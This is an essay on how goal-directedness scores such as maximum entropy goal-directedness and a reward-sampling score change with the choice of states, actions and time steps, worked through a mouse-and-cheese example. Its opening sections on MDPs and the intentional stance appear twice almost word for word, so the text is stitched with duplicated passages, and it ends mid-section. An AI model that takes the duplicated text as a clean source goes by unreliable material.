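# How behavioural goal-directedness scores depend on the choice of states, actions and time steps

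## Scores of goal-directedness and the encodings they are computed on

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour looks aimed at an outcome. AI safety researchers want to measure it because many of the harms they fear from advanced AI would come from systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Several formal scores now exist, and each computes a number from a description of behaviour. To write that description, researchers must decide what counts as a state of the world, what counts as an action, and how long a time step lasts. The same behaviour can be described in many ways, and the score can change with the description.

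A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with a piece of cheese at one end. It smells the cheese, walks over and eats it. One observer might record this as a single choice between left and right. Another might record every footstep, noting the paw and the length of the stride. A third might use a camera to record the mouse's position every tenth of a second, so that a ten-second walk becomes a hundred small movements. All three accounts are accurate. If a goal-directedness score is low on one account and high on another, we need to know how much of the difference is due to the mouse and how much to the description.

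### Behaviour as a Markov decision process

Both scores below start from a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state has to include anything from the past that still matters. One example is the grid world in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The states are the cells of a square grid, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

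A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). A reward function assigns a number to each state or to each transition between states, and a utility function assigns a number to each outcome. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a stream of rewards is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. The reward function here is a guess about the agent's goal, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is part of the problem the agent has to solve.

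An encoding is the choice of states, actions and time step used to model a physical system as an MDP. Splitting replaces one state or action with several that represent the same thing in finer detail, and merging does the reverse. Merging partitions the states or actions into groups. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) defines a state abstraction as a map from each concrete state to an abstract one, and treats the parameter values of an action the same way. Time steps can also be merged, as when ten steps of a tenth of a second become one step of one second.

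### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes his contrast between two ways of predicting. From the physical stance, we work out what will happen from the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's make-up. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs and desires. To predict the mouse's behaviour from the physical stance, we would need to know about its nerves, its muscles and the drift of odour through the corridor, whereas from the intentional stance we need to know where the cheese is. According to *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022), we should interpret a system as an agent if the intentional stance gives better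 predictions than the physical one. (A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent sees only in part.)

This theory takes the observer into account from the start. Orseau, McGill and Legg hold that the classification is relative to the observer, since observers differ in what they know and in how efficiently they can apply each stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), formalise "as-if" agency mathematically, and the sequel stresses that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and treats agency itself as relative to a frame of reference. The dependence on encodings is narrower. If two observers know exactly the same things about the same mouse and differ only in how they list its actions, Dennett's test, as I have stated it so far, gives them no reason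 to disagree.

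## Scores of goal-directedness and the encodings they are computed on

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour looks aimed at an outcome. AI safety researchers want to measure it because many of the harms they fear from advanced AI would come from systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Several formal scores now exist, and each is calculated from a description of behaviour. To write that description, someone has to decide what counts as a state of the world, what counts as an action, and how long a time step lasts. The same behaviour can be described in many ways, and the score can change with the description.

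A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with a piece of cheese at one end. It smells the cheese, walks over and eats it. An observer could record this as a single choice between left and right, as a series of footfalls with the paw and stride length of each, or as the mouse's position every tenth of a second, which turns a ten-second walk into a hundred small movements. All three are true accounts of the same walk. If a goal-directedness score is low on one account and high on another, how much of the difference is due to the mouse, and how much to the description?

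### Behaviour as a Markov decision process

Both scores below start from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state has to include anything from the past that still matters. The grid world in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a simple example. The states are the cells of a square grid, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

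A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or to each transition between states, and a utility function assigns one to each outcome. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a stream of rewards is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. The reward function here is a guess about what the agent is after, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is part of the problem the agent has to solve.

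An encoding is the choice of states, actions and time step that turns a physical system into an MDP. Splitting replaces one state or action with several that represent the same thing in more detail, and merging does the reverse. Merging amounts to partitioning the states or actions. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) defines a state abstraction as a map from each concrete state to an abstract one, and treats the parameters of an action the same way. Time steps can also merge, as when ten steps of a tenth of a second become one step of one second.

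### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer may ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps to predict what it will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe his contrast between two stances in *Agents and Devices*. From the physical stance, one predicts what will happen from the laws of physics and what one knows of the thing's make-up. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on its beliefs and desires. To predict the mouse's behaviour from the physical stance, an observer would need to know about its nerves, its muscles and the drift of odour through the corridor, whereas from the intentional stance the observer needs to know little more than where the cheese is. As Biehl and Virgo (2022) state the test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (a POMDP is an MDP whose state the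 agent sees only in part), a system counts as an agent if the intentional stance gives better predictions than the physical one.

Orseau, McGill and Legg hold that the classification is relative to the observer, since observers differ in what they know and in how efficiently they can apply each stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), formalise "as-if" agency mathematically, and the sequel stresses that one system generally allows many interpretations as an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and treats agency itself as relative to a frame of reference. Dependence on the encoding is a narrower matter. If two observers know the same things about a mouse and differ only in how they list its actions, Dennett's test gives them no reason to disagree.

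Turning the test into a number requires a model of what a goal predicts and a rival prediction to compare it with. Dennett's rival prediction comes from physics, which is rarely practical for a mouse or a neural network. Both scores use chance instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares the goal hypothesis with actions picked uniformly at random. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines the reward-sampling score, which compares it with whole policies picked uniformly at random. Both scores therefore depend on the encoding, which determines the actions or policies that can be picked.

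### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Suppose the hypothesis is that the mouse wants cheese, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. If we predicted from this that the mouse would always turn the right way, a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis, even though an agent can have a goal and still make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make a separate prediction for each expected utility that some policy could attain. They use the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy, so that they assume only a level of success. (The entropy of a choice is −Σ p log p over the probabilities p of the actions, and it is greatest when all of them are equal.)

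For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · U(s, a′))

where U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. This is the soft-optimal policy, and β is its rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows the better actions take over, and in the limit only the best remain. A negative β favours the worst. When decisions follow one another, the value of an action must include what comes after it, so the calculation runs backwards from the last step:

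Q(s, a, t) = E( U_t + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s′, a′, t+1)) )

Here s′ is the next state, and the logarithm of summed exponentials is a softened maximum over the next actions a′. The soft-optimal policy replaces U in the one-step formula with Q. MacDermott and colleagues use MDPs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

The score is the accuracy of the best-fitting member of this family, less the accuracy of a uniform guess:

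MEG(π) = max over β of E Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) )

The expectation is over the real policy's behaviour, and |A| is the number of actions. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Fitting β is easy in principle, because accuracy is a concave function of β whose slope is the real mouse's expected utility minus the model mouse's. The best fit is where the two utilities are equal. In the left-or-right encoding, a mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five scores 0.19, and one that always goes there scores 0.69.

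When the utility function is unknown, as it often is, MEG is the maximum over a class of candidate utility functions, which may include every function of some chosen target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the only candidates that matter are a preference for cheese, a preference against it, and indifference.

MacDermott and colleagues computed both the known-utility and unknown-utility scores in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. The known-utility score fell from 37.8 nats with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. It was lower for larger goals because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The unknown-utility score stayed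 between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved like an agent rewarded only for reaching those. For the one-square goal, the unknown-utility score was 34.3, below the known-utility score of 37.8. The definition rules this out if the candidate utility functions include the true reward. The likely cause is the search over utility functions, which used a neural network to represent them and an algorithm that guarantees only a lower bound on the score.

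MEG also has several proven properties. It is never negative and never exceeds the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions. This upper bound holds because a log-probability is at most zero, which leaves at most the subtracted term. Uniform behaviour scores 0. A uniquely optimal policy reaches the upper bound, and so does a uniquely worst one, since consistent failure is as hard to produce by accident as consistent success. Multiplying the utility by a non-zero constant or adding a constant to it does not change the score. An agent also scores 0 for any utility that its decisions cannot affect. Finally, if the decisions influence a variable T only through another variable S, the score for S is at least as high as the score for T. Replacing a target variable with a finer one that fixes its value can therefore raise MEG but cannot lower it, as long as the decisions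 stay the same.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise the definition in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that in a maze without cheese, every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so any agent would count as directed at anything beyond its influence. This objection fails against the formula because all policies then have the same expected utility, so the family of predictions contains only the uniform policy and every mouse scores 0. They concede this in a footnote but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, which is true but does little to weaken the definition.

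Rajcic and Søgaard's black hole is a better example, because here the verdict does depend on how one sets up the model, as they claim. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it turns. If the target variable records only whether the mouse is in the hole, every mouse again scores 0. If it also records the side from which the mouse fell in, a mouse that always falls in from the left gets the maximum score.

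### The reward-sampling score

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) note in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* that every policy is optimal for some reward function if rewards may depend on the state and the action. Finding such a reward function is therefore no evidence that the policy is goal-directed. They instead ask what share of all reward functions the policy is optimal for. Xu and Rivera develop this idea with three ways of drawing a policy at random.

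Uniform policy sampling picks an action for each state with equal probabilities, so each deterministic policy (one fixed action per state) has probability 1/|A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Uniform reward sampling draws a reward between −1 and 1 independently for every state or every transition, then takes a policy optimal for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling modifies uniform reward sampling by giving a reward to only k of the N transitions and zero to the rest. Xu and Rivera either draw k at random between 1 and N or fix it at 1% of N. They treat sparse rewards as simple ones and expect them to favour policies that look far ahead.

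The score is a ratio of two of these probabilities. In the basic version,

G(π) = P(π | uniform reward sampling) / P(π | uniform policy sampling) = P(π | uniform reward sampling) · |A|^|S|

A value of 1 means that the policy is as common among optimal policies as among random ones. The numerator can use sparse reward sampling instead of uniform reward sampling. Dividing the probability under sparse sampling by the probability under uniform sampling measures the simplicity of the goals that the policy fits. To allow for imperfect agents, Xu and Rivera add a step that draws a tolerance ε and accepts policies within ε of the optimum.

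Nobody can enumerate all reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio indirectly. They generate each policy by one of the two methods, chosen by coin toss, and train a classifier to tell which method was used. If the classifier assigns probability p to reward sampling, the score is p/(1 − p) by Bayes' rule. Their test environments had ten states, four actions, deterministic transitions and γ = 0.9, and every state had an action that led straight back to it. These self-loops were the most informative feature, and policies that used many of them were more likely to be random.

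The pattern vanished in environments with random, unstructured transitions, where 10,000 draws of the rewards gave hardly any optimal policy more than once. Ten states and four actions allow about a million policies, so repeats would also be rare if all policies were equally likely to be optimal, and the test could have missed a mild preference for some of them. Still, the result suggests that the score depends on the structure of the transition graph, which the encoding partly determines.

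### Where the encoding enters the formulas

The list of actions affects MEG most visibly through the term log(1/|A|). With two actions, a fully predictable choice can contribute at most log 2, about 0.69, while with sixteen kinds of footfall it can contribute up to log 16, about 2.77. The list also shapes the soft-optimal policy, because "as random as possible" means random over the listed actions. Suppose that m of the next actions share a value q and the others are much worse. For positive β, the softened maximum is then about q + (log m)/β. Splitting one good action into m copies therefore raises the computed value of the state where it is available, even though the mouse can do nothing new there.

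Summing over time steps has a similar effect. MacDermott and colleagues explain the rising maximum score by saying that a larger decision problem offers more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. That seems right for a longer maze, but it is only partly right when behaviour in the same corridor is recorded in shorter time steps. The finer record does add some evidence, since it shows that the mouse never hesitated or turned back. But the random behaviour that the mouse is compared with also changes with the encoding, and is sometimes very easy to beat. A mouse that makes one random choice between left and right gets the cheese half the time. One that chooses at random every tenth of a second wanders around the middle of the corridor and almost never reaches the cheese within ten seconds.

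Splitting a state or an action increases the factor |A|^|S| in the reward-sampling score. With four actions, for example, splitting one of ten states in two multiplies the number of policies by four. The probability under reward sampling also changes, generally by a factor that doesn't cancel this increase. One reason is that each state's reward is drawn independently. A room encoded as one state gets one reward, while a room encoded as ten tiles gets ten, and the best of ten draws tends to beat a single draw. The number of rewards on transitions grows in the same way, and a rule such as "one per cent of transitions" covers a different part of the physical world in each encoding. Discounting also depends on the encoding, because the discount factor applies per time step. At γ = 0.9, cheese a hundred time steps away is worth less than one thirty-thousandth of cheese available now.

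The same problem arises in a neighbouring field. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) warns that its measure of how many goals a person can reach can be distorted when some goals come in many more variations than others. For models whose histories branch like a tree, it suggests treating each state as a possible goal, which avoids the need for a separate list of goals. The measure still depends on the list of states, which is also arbitrary.

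### When two encodings describe the same behaviour

A change of score is the encoding's doing only if the behaviour really stayed the same, and that needs a criterion. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys what different abstractions have to preserve: the transitions, the rewards, the values of actions, the policy, or predictions of future observations. Rewards and values cannot serve here, because they are the hypotheses under test. What is left is what physically happens. Let f send each fine state to a coarse one and g each fine action to a coarse one. The two encodings describe the same physical behaviour if, for every fine state s and fine action a,

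T₂(X | f(s), g(a)) = Σ T₁(s′ | s, a), summed over the fine states s′ with f(s′) = X

π₂(B | f(s)) = Σ π₁(a′ | s), summed over the fine actions a′ with g(a′) = B

where T₁ and π₁ are the transition probabilities and policy of the fine encoding, and T₂ and π₂ those of the coarse one. The chance that the mouse goes left, for example, must equal the total chance of all the ways of going left. Every history that the coarse encoding can express then has the same probability in both. For a change of clock, one long step stands for a run of short ones, and g takes the whole run of small movements to a single action.

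The condition on transitions has to hold for every action, including those the mouse never takes. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* notes that some abstractions preserve only what matters under one fixed policy. Those abstractions leave out information that these scores need. MEG compares the mouse's behaviour with what other policies would have achieved, so MacDermott and colleagues say it can't be computed from observation alone.

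A policy over fine-grained actions determines the policy that results from merging them, but a coarse policy does not determine how to split an action's probability. For example, if "left" has probability 0.8 and is split into "left, starting with the left paw" and "left, starting with the right paw", the coarse record does not show how the 0.8 divides between them. If the two actions differ physically, one can find the division by observing the mouse. But if they are only two labels for the same movement, someone has to choose the division, and the score may depend on that choice.

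MEG's proved invariance covers rescaling the utility, which changes the numbers attached to outcomes. It does not cover re-encoding, which changes the list of actions over which the formula computes entropy and chance. In the older maximum causal entropy method, doubling the utility raises the log-probability of a faultless mouse's choice from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse wanted the cheese more. MacDermott and colleagues redesigned the calculation to prevent this, so doubling the utility now only halves the best β. No free parameter makes a similar adjustment for a longer list of actions.

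MEG also does not depend on which variables are labelled "mechanism". An earlier algorithm for discovering agents, by Kenton and colleagues, finds an agent in the mouse example only when certain variables have that label, whereas MEG gives the same score either way. Arghal and colleagues test another kind of invariance on a language model that navigates grids. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped start and goal, and found no statistically significant difference in any of their measures. This is good evidence that the model is steady under these changes, but each change preserves the number of cells, actions and steps on the shortest path, so the test cannot show how a finer grid or shorter time steps would affect the measures.

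MacDermott and colleagues concede in their limitations section that MEG may change when a target or a decision has many possible values instead of two. They advise reading the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. That advice works well for a variable nobody measured, because a low score then means only that the evidence is missing. It works less well when the same action is listed twice, because the formula counts the second label even though it provides no evidence about the mouse.

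## A mouse seeking cheese, with its actions counted differently

The simplest way to change an encoding is to list one action as two. The mouse is a good first example because it makes only one decision, so readers can calculate the effect on its MEG by hand.

In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse smells where the cheese is, then moves towards it or away from it. With these two actions, a mouse that gets the cheese four times in five scores 0.19 nats, and one that always gets it scores 0.69. For the first mouse, the best-fitting soft-optimal policy has β = log 2. Then e^β is 2 and e^−β is 0.5, so the probability of "towards" is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The score is the average log-probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's choices, −0.50, minus the −0.69 for choosing uniformly at random.

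### The formula for one decision and two outcomes

Suppose now that the encoding lists n actions, of which k are sure to lead to the cheese and the rest are sure not to. A soft-optimal policy gives equal probability to actions of equal utility. If it reaches the cheese with total probability m, each of the k good actions gets m/k and each of the others gets (1 − m)/(n − k). A uniform guess gives every action 1/n. For a mouse that gets the cheese with probability p, the average advantage of the soft-optimal prediction over the uniform guess is therefore

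p · log( (m/k) / (1/n) ) + (1 − p) · log( ((1 − m)/(n − k)) / (1/n) )

Let q = k/n be the base rate, which is the chance that a randomly picked action leads to the cheese. The expression simplifies to

p · log(m/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − m)/(1 − q))

Changing β moves m anywhere between 0 and 1, and the expression is greatest when m = p. So

MEG = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the mouse's success rate from the base rate. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the divergence is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) over every outcome x. It measures how much log-probability a forecaster loses on average by predicting with Q instead of P when outcomes follow P. It is 0 when P and Q are the same and has no upper limit, because Q can assign a probability near 0 to an outcome that is common under P.

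The result depends only on the mouse's success rate p, which anyone could estimate by watching enough walks, and the base rate q, which depends on the list of actions.

### One mouse, five lists

"Towards" can be split into "towards, left paw first" and "towards, right paw first", even if the mouse always leads with its left paw. Both actions lead to the cheese, and their probabilities add up to 0.8, so the mouse's behaviour hasn't changed. But two of the three actions now lead to the cheese, so q is 2/3 and the score falls to 0.044, less than a quarter of what it was. Splitting "away" instead makes q 1/3 and raises the score to 0.46. With four actions towards the cheese and one away, q is 4/5, which equals the mouse's success rate. The mouse then scores 0, the same as a mouse with no interest in cheese.

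MacDermott and colleagues give only the values 0.19 and 0.69. The other values below are illustrations calculated from their definition, for three mice that differ in how often they get the cheese.

| Ways towards / away | Base rate q | Score: cheese 4 times in 5 | Best β for that mouse | Score: always gets it | Score: gets it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
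| 2 / 1 | 2/3 | 0.044 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.059 |
| 1 / 2 | 1/3 | 0.46 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.059 |
| 4 / 1 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 9 / 1 | 9/10 | 0.044 | −0.41 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The list of actions can affect the order of the mice's scores as well as their scale. If both mice beat the base rate, the more successful one still scores higher, but otherwise the order can change. With four ways towards the cheese on the list, the mouse that never misses and the mouse that ignores the cheese both score log 1.25. With nine ways, the mouse that ignores the cheese scores almost five times as high as the one that never misses.

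In the last row the best β for the 4-in-5 mouse is negative, so the best-fitting hypothesis is that it avoids cheese. Under MEG, consistent avoidance also counts as goal-directed, but MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could give the score a minus sign whenever the policy does worse than random. With that sign, the same mouse would score +0.46 on one list of actions and −0.044 on another, where it would count as avoiding cheese because the list includes nine ways to walk to the cheese.

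As an observer lists more ways of going away from the cheese, q falls and the score grows without bound. By choosing which actions to list, the observer can bring the score of the mouse that goes towards the cheese 4 times in 5 as close as they like to any number from 0 upwards.

The proven bounds on MEG hold however the actions are counted, but a mouse that always reaches the cheese can still score well below the upper bound. With three actions, the highest possible score is log 3, or 1.10. The mouse gets this score when two of the actions lead away from the cheese, but only 0.41 when two of them lead to it. The proof guarantees the maximum only for a uniquely optimal policy, and always leading with the left paw is no longer uniquely optimal once leading with the right paw counts as a separate action that also reaches the cheese.

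### Red buses and blue buses

Choice theorists met this difficulty in 1960. The year before, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed a model in which each option has a positive number, and people choose from any set of options with probabilities proportional to those numbers (Becker and DeGroot, 1974, *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*). The economist Gerard Debreu objected in a review of Luce's book. His example, according to Blavatskyy (2024) in *Debreu's choice model*, was a choice between a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor.

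The example is now better known with buses. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* describes a traveller who can go by car or by bus in the same time. Luce's rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If some of the buses are red and some blue, and the modeller lists the colours as separate options, the rule gives the car only 1/3. But the colour of the buses should not affect whether the traveller drives, so the car should stay at 1/2 and the two colours should share the other half.

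The soft-optimal policy is Luce's rule with exp(β · U) as each action's weight, so it has the same defect. If β stays at log 2, adding a second way of going towards the cheese raises the predicted success rate from 0.80 to 0.89, and adding a second way of going away lowers it to 0.67. MEG then refits β, which brings the prediction back to 0.80 when there is one decision with two outcomes. The uniform guess has no parameter to refit, so its success rate stays at 2/3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. The whole change in the mouse's score therefore comes from this baseline. When there are many decisions, a single β has to fit all of them, so the fitted predictions can also be wrong.

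Whether people behave as Luce's rule predicts is an empirical matter. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested it in *LESS is More*, because robots often use the rule to predict where people will go and to infer what they want. In robotics it goes by the name of the Boltzmann model, and the options are whole trajectories. The replacement that Bobu and colleagues propose borrows from a model by Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, in which a person first picks an attribute ("bus") and then an option that has it ("red bus"). It gives a trajectory ξ the probability

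P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

where R is the reward, and the sum adds up how similar ξ is to every available trajectory ξ′, itself included. (For a continuous range of trajectories the sum becomes an integral.) The similarity s follows a bell curve, high for trajectories with nearly the same features and falling towards zero as the features diverge. Two identical trajectories thus get half the weight each, and listing both has no effect on anything else.

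For the main test, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each person chose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group had one good route on each side of the obstacle, and 47.5 per cent of them went left. The other group had two extra routes on the right, of the same length and with the same number of turns. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, while the corrected model predicts 47.5 per cent. The observed share was 41 per cent.

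That differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. But only 37 people made the second choice, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of a match. An equivalence test, which measures how close a match the data can establish, favoured the corrected model only moderately (a distance of 0.22 against 0.39, where smaller is better). For this test Bobu and colleagues set the crowding by hand, at one for the left route and three for each right route, so the result supports grouping similar routes together but does not test the bell curve.

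In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, the robot recovered the demonstrator's true preferences best when it assumed whichever model had generated the data. The correction therefore improves inference only to the extent that people group similar options, as the first study suggests they do.

The last experiment by Bobu and colleagues comes closest to the problem with the mouse. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep the mug away from a laptop, and the robot had to infer their preferences from the movement. A robot cannot list every possible movement of a seven-jointed arm, so it compares the demonstration with a sample of alternatives. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 alternatives to 1,000, and measured how much the robot's conclusions varied between samples of the same size. Given a single demonstration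 of the laptop task, the corrected model's conclusions varied less with samples of 10, 30 and 100, and the two models did equally well with larger samples. When the robot learned from all twelve people at once, the Boltzmann model's conclusions varied less. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few unusual demonstrations, with hardly any similar alternatives in the sample, then dominate the Boltzmann inference. This keeps the conclusion the same from sample to sample, even if it is wrong.

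So the correction reduces the dependence on an arbitrary list in some conditions and increases it in others. The modeller also has to choose which features to use when judging similarity. Changing MEG to merge duplicate actions would require the same kind of judgement, about whether leading with the left paw and leading with the right are two actions or one.

A similar problem arises in training language models. Developers commonly fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method ranks each answer by its average win rate against all the answers in the dataset, so adding near-copies of an answer that usually loses raises the average of whatever beats it. Splitting the mouse's "away" action has much the same effect. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-copies can significantly shift the standard reward function,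 and that a version which gives less weight to similar answers avoids this. In their case study, with language models as judges, adding near-copies changed the standard method's output significantly more than the weighted method's.

### Splitting and merging outcomes

Dividing outcomes affects the score differently from dividing actions. If the utility function is known, and both halves of a divided outcome keep the old utility, the score does not change, because the soft-optimal policy depends only on the expected utility of each action. How finely outcomes are divided matters when the utility function is unknown and the candidates are all the functions of a target variable. Finer outcomes then allow more candidates, so they can raise the score but not lower it. In the simplest case, the mouse makes a single decision in a fixed situation, and each action always leads to the same outcome.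 Any pattern of outcomes can then be fitted by some candidate, so the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the mouse brings about each outcome and how often random action would.

For the list with two ways towards the cheese and one away, the target variable can record which paw the mouse led with as well as whether it got the cheese. The mouse that always leads with its left paw then scores 0.60 instead of 0.044. A mouse that gets the cheese just as often but uses both paws equally stays at 0.044. The two mice do behave differently, but few people would call the difference a goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the target variable is the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

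Other refinements reveal something that looks more like motivation. With the plain two-action list, suppose a mouse always gets the cheese when it is on the left but only six times in ten when it is on the right. The mouse succeeds four times in five overall, so it scores 0.19 if the target variable records only whether it gets the cheese. If the target also records which side the cheese was on, the score rises to 0.36, the average of 0.69 for the left and 0.02 for the right. With a badly chosen target, even a mouse that never misses the cheese can score 0. This happens if the target records only the end of the corridor where the mouse finishes, because it finishes at each end half the time.

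Merging outcomes also lowers the score when an observer counts several of them as success. Imagine a mouse facing ten holes, with one action for each, that always enters the third. If the hypothesis is that it wants the third hole, the mouse scores log 10, or 2.30. If the hypothesis is that it wants either of two holes, including the third, the score is 1.61. It drops to 1.20 with three holes and 0.92 with four.

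The CliffWorld experiment by MacDermott and colleagues is a larger version of the mouse example, with many decisions. The goal covers one to four squares, and the agent gets +10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

| Goal squares | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

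Their summary mentions only a decrease in the known-utility score, and they do not discuss the rise at the fourth square. Random variation cannot explain the rise, since they describe the known-utility calculation as deterministic.

The definition allows a wider goal to score higher. For an optimal policy the best β is infinite, and the soft-optimal policy then divides its probability equally among the best actions. Each step therefore contributes the logarithm of the number of actions divided by the number that tie for best. A wider goal often lowers the score by creating ties, for example by giving the agent several ways to stay inside the goal. But an extra goal square can also raise the score by breaking a tie, if it makes one of two equally good routes better than the other. This may have happened at the fourth square. The rule that wider goals give lower scores holds for the ten holes,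 but not for MDPs in general.

The experiment also changed the reward, and the policy with it, while the grid, the actions and the time steps stayed the same, so it does not isolate the effect of encoding. It shows that the known-utility score depends on how broad the hypothesised goal is. A test of how the score depends on the level of detail in the description would keep the policy fixed and, for example, record the four squares nearest the goal as a single state.

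### How far the appeal to evidence goes

MacDermott and colleagues advise reading MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that advice is mostly right for outcomes. The mouse that is reliable only on the left scores higher when the record includes the side, as it should, because the longer record contains a regularity that the shorter one left out. A mouse that scores 0 on the end of the corridor may score well on cheese, and the two results are consistent.

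With cheese as the target, splitting the actions lowers the score from 0.19 to 0.044. The three-action score is the same whether the mouse always leads with its left paw, always leads with its right, or switches between them, so the drop cannot reflect anything the observer learned by watching the paws.

Counting the actions differently changes the rival hypothesis. Suppose the mouse takes ten walks and gets the cheese on eight. These walks favour the goal hypothesis by about 7 to 1 over uniform choice from the two-action list. The odds are about 1.5 to 1 if "towards" is divided into two actions, and about 99 to 1 if "away" is divided instead. All three figures somewhat overstate the support for the goal hypothesis, because β is fitted to the same walks. Each figure correctly compares two hypotheses, but "the mouse acts at random" is a different claim in each case, since it implies cheese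 on half, two thirds or one third of the walks.

A defender of MEG could reply that one of these claims may be right. If a robot has exactly four motor commands, and a known fault makes it issue them at random, then uniform choice among the four could really happen, and we could measure the base rate. That seems to me the best case for the evidential reading, but it depends on knowing how the system would behave without a goal, which nobody has specified for the mouse. The question also arises in later work. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what its abilities would allow, but a score of 0 on its measure still means random performance.

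*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that some goal can explain nearly any system that turns inputs into outputs, so a further principle, such as maximum entropy, is needed to pick out the meaningful cases. It also argues that the choice of reference point is arbitrary. The mouse example supports this concern for MEG, because the maximum-entropy policy is different on each list. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but the example does not establish that. The mouse gets the cheese four times in five on all five lists, and the lists differ only in how often a mouse with no goal would get it. An observer can also move the cheese and see whether the mouse follows.

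## A robot choosing a room, with the rooms divided differently

In the mouse example, a longer list of actions changed only the baseline, which is how often a mouse acting at random would reach the cheese. Xu and Rivera's reward-sampling score also has a random baseline, but it samples goals at random too. A policy scores above 1 if it is more common among policies that are optimal for random reward functions than among random policies. Each state has its own reward, so dividing a room into more states also adds to the goals the robot might have.

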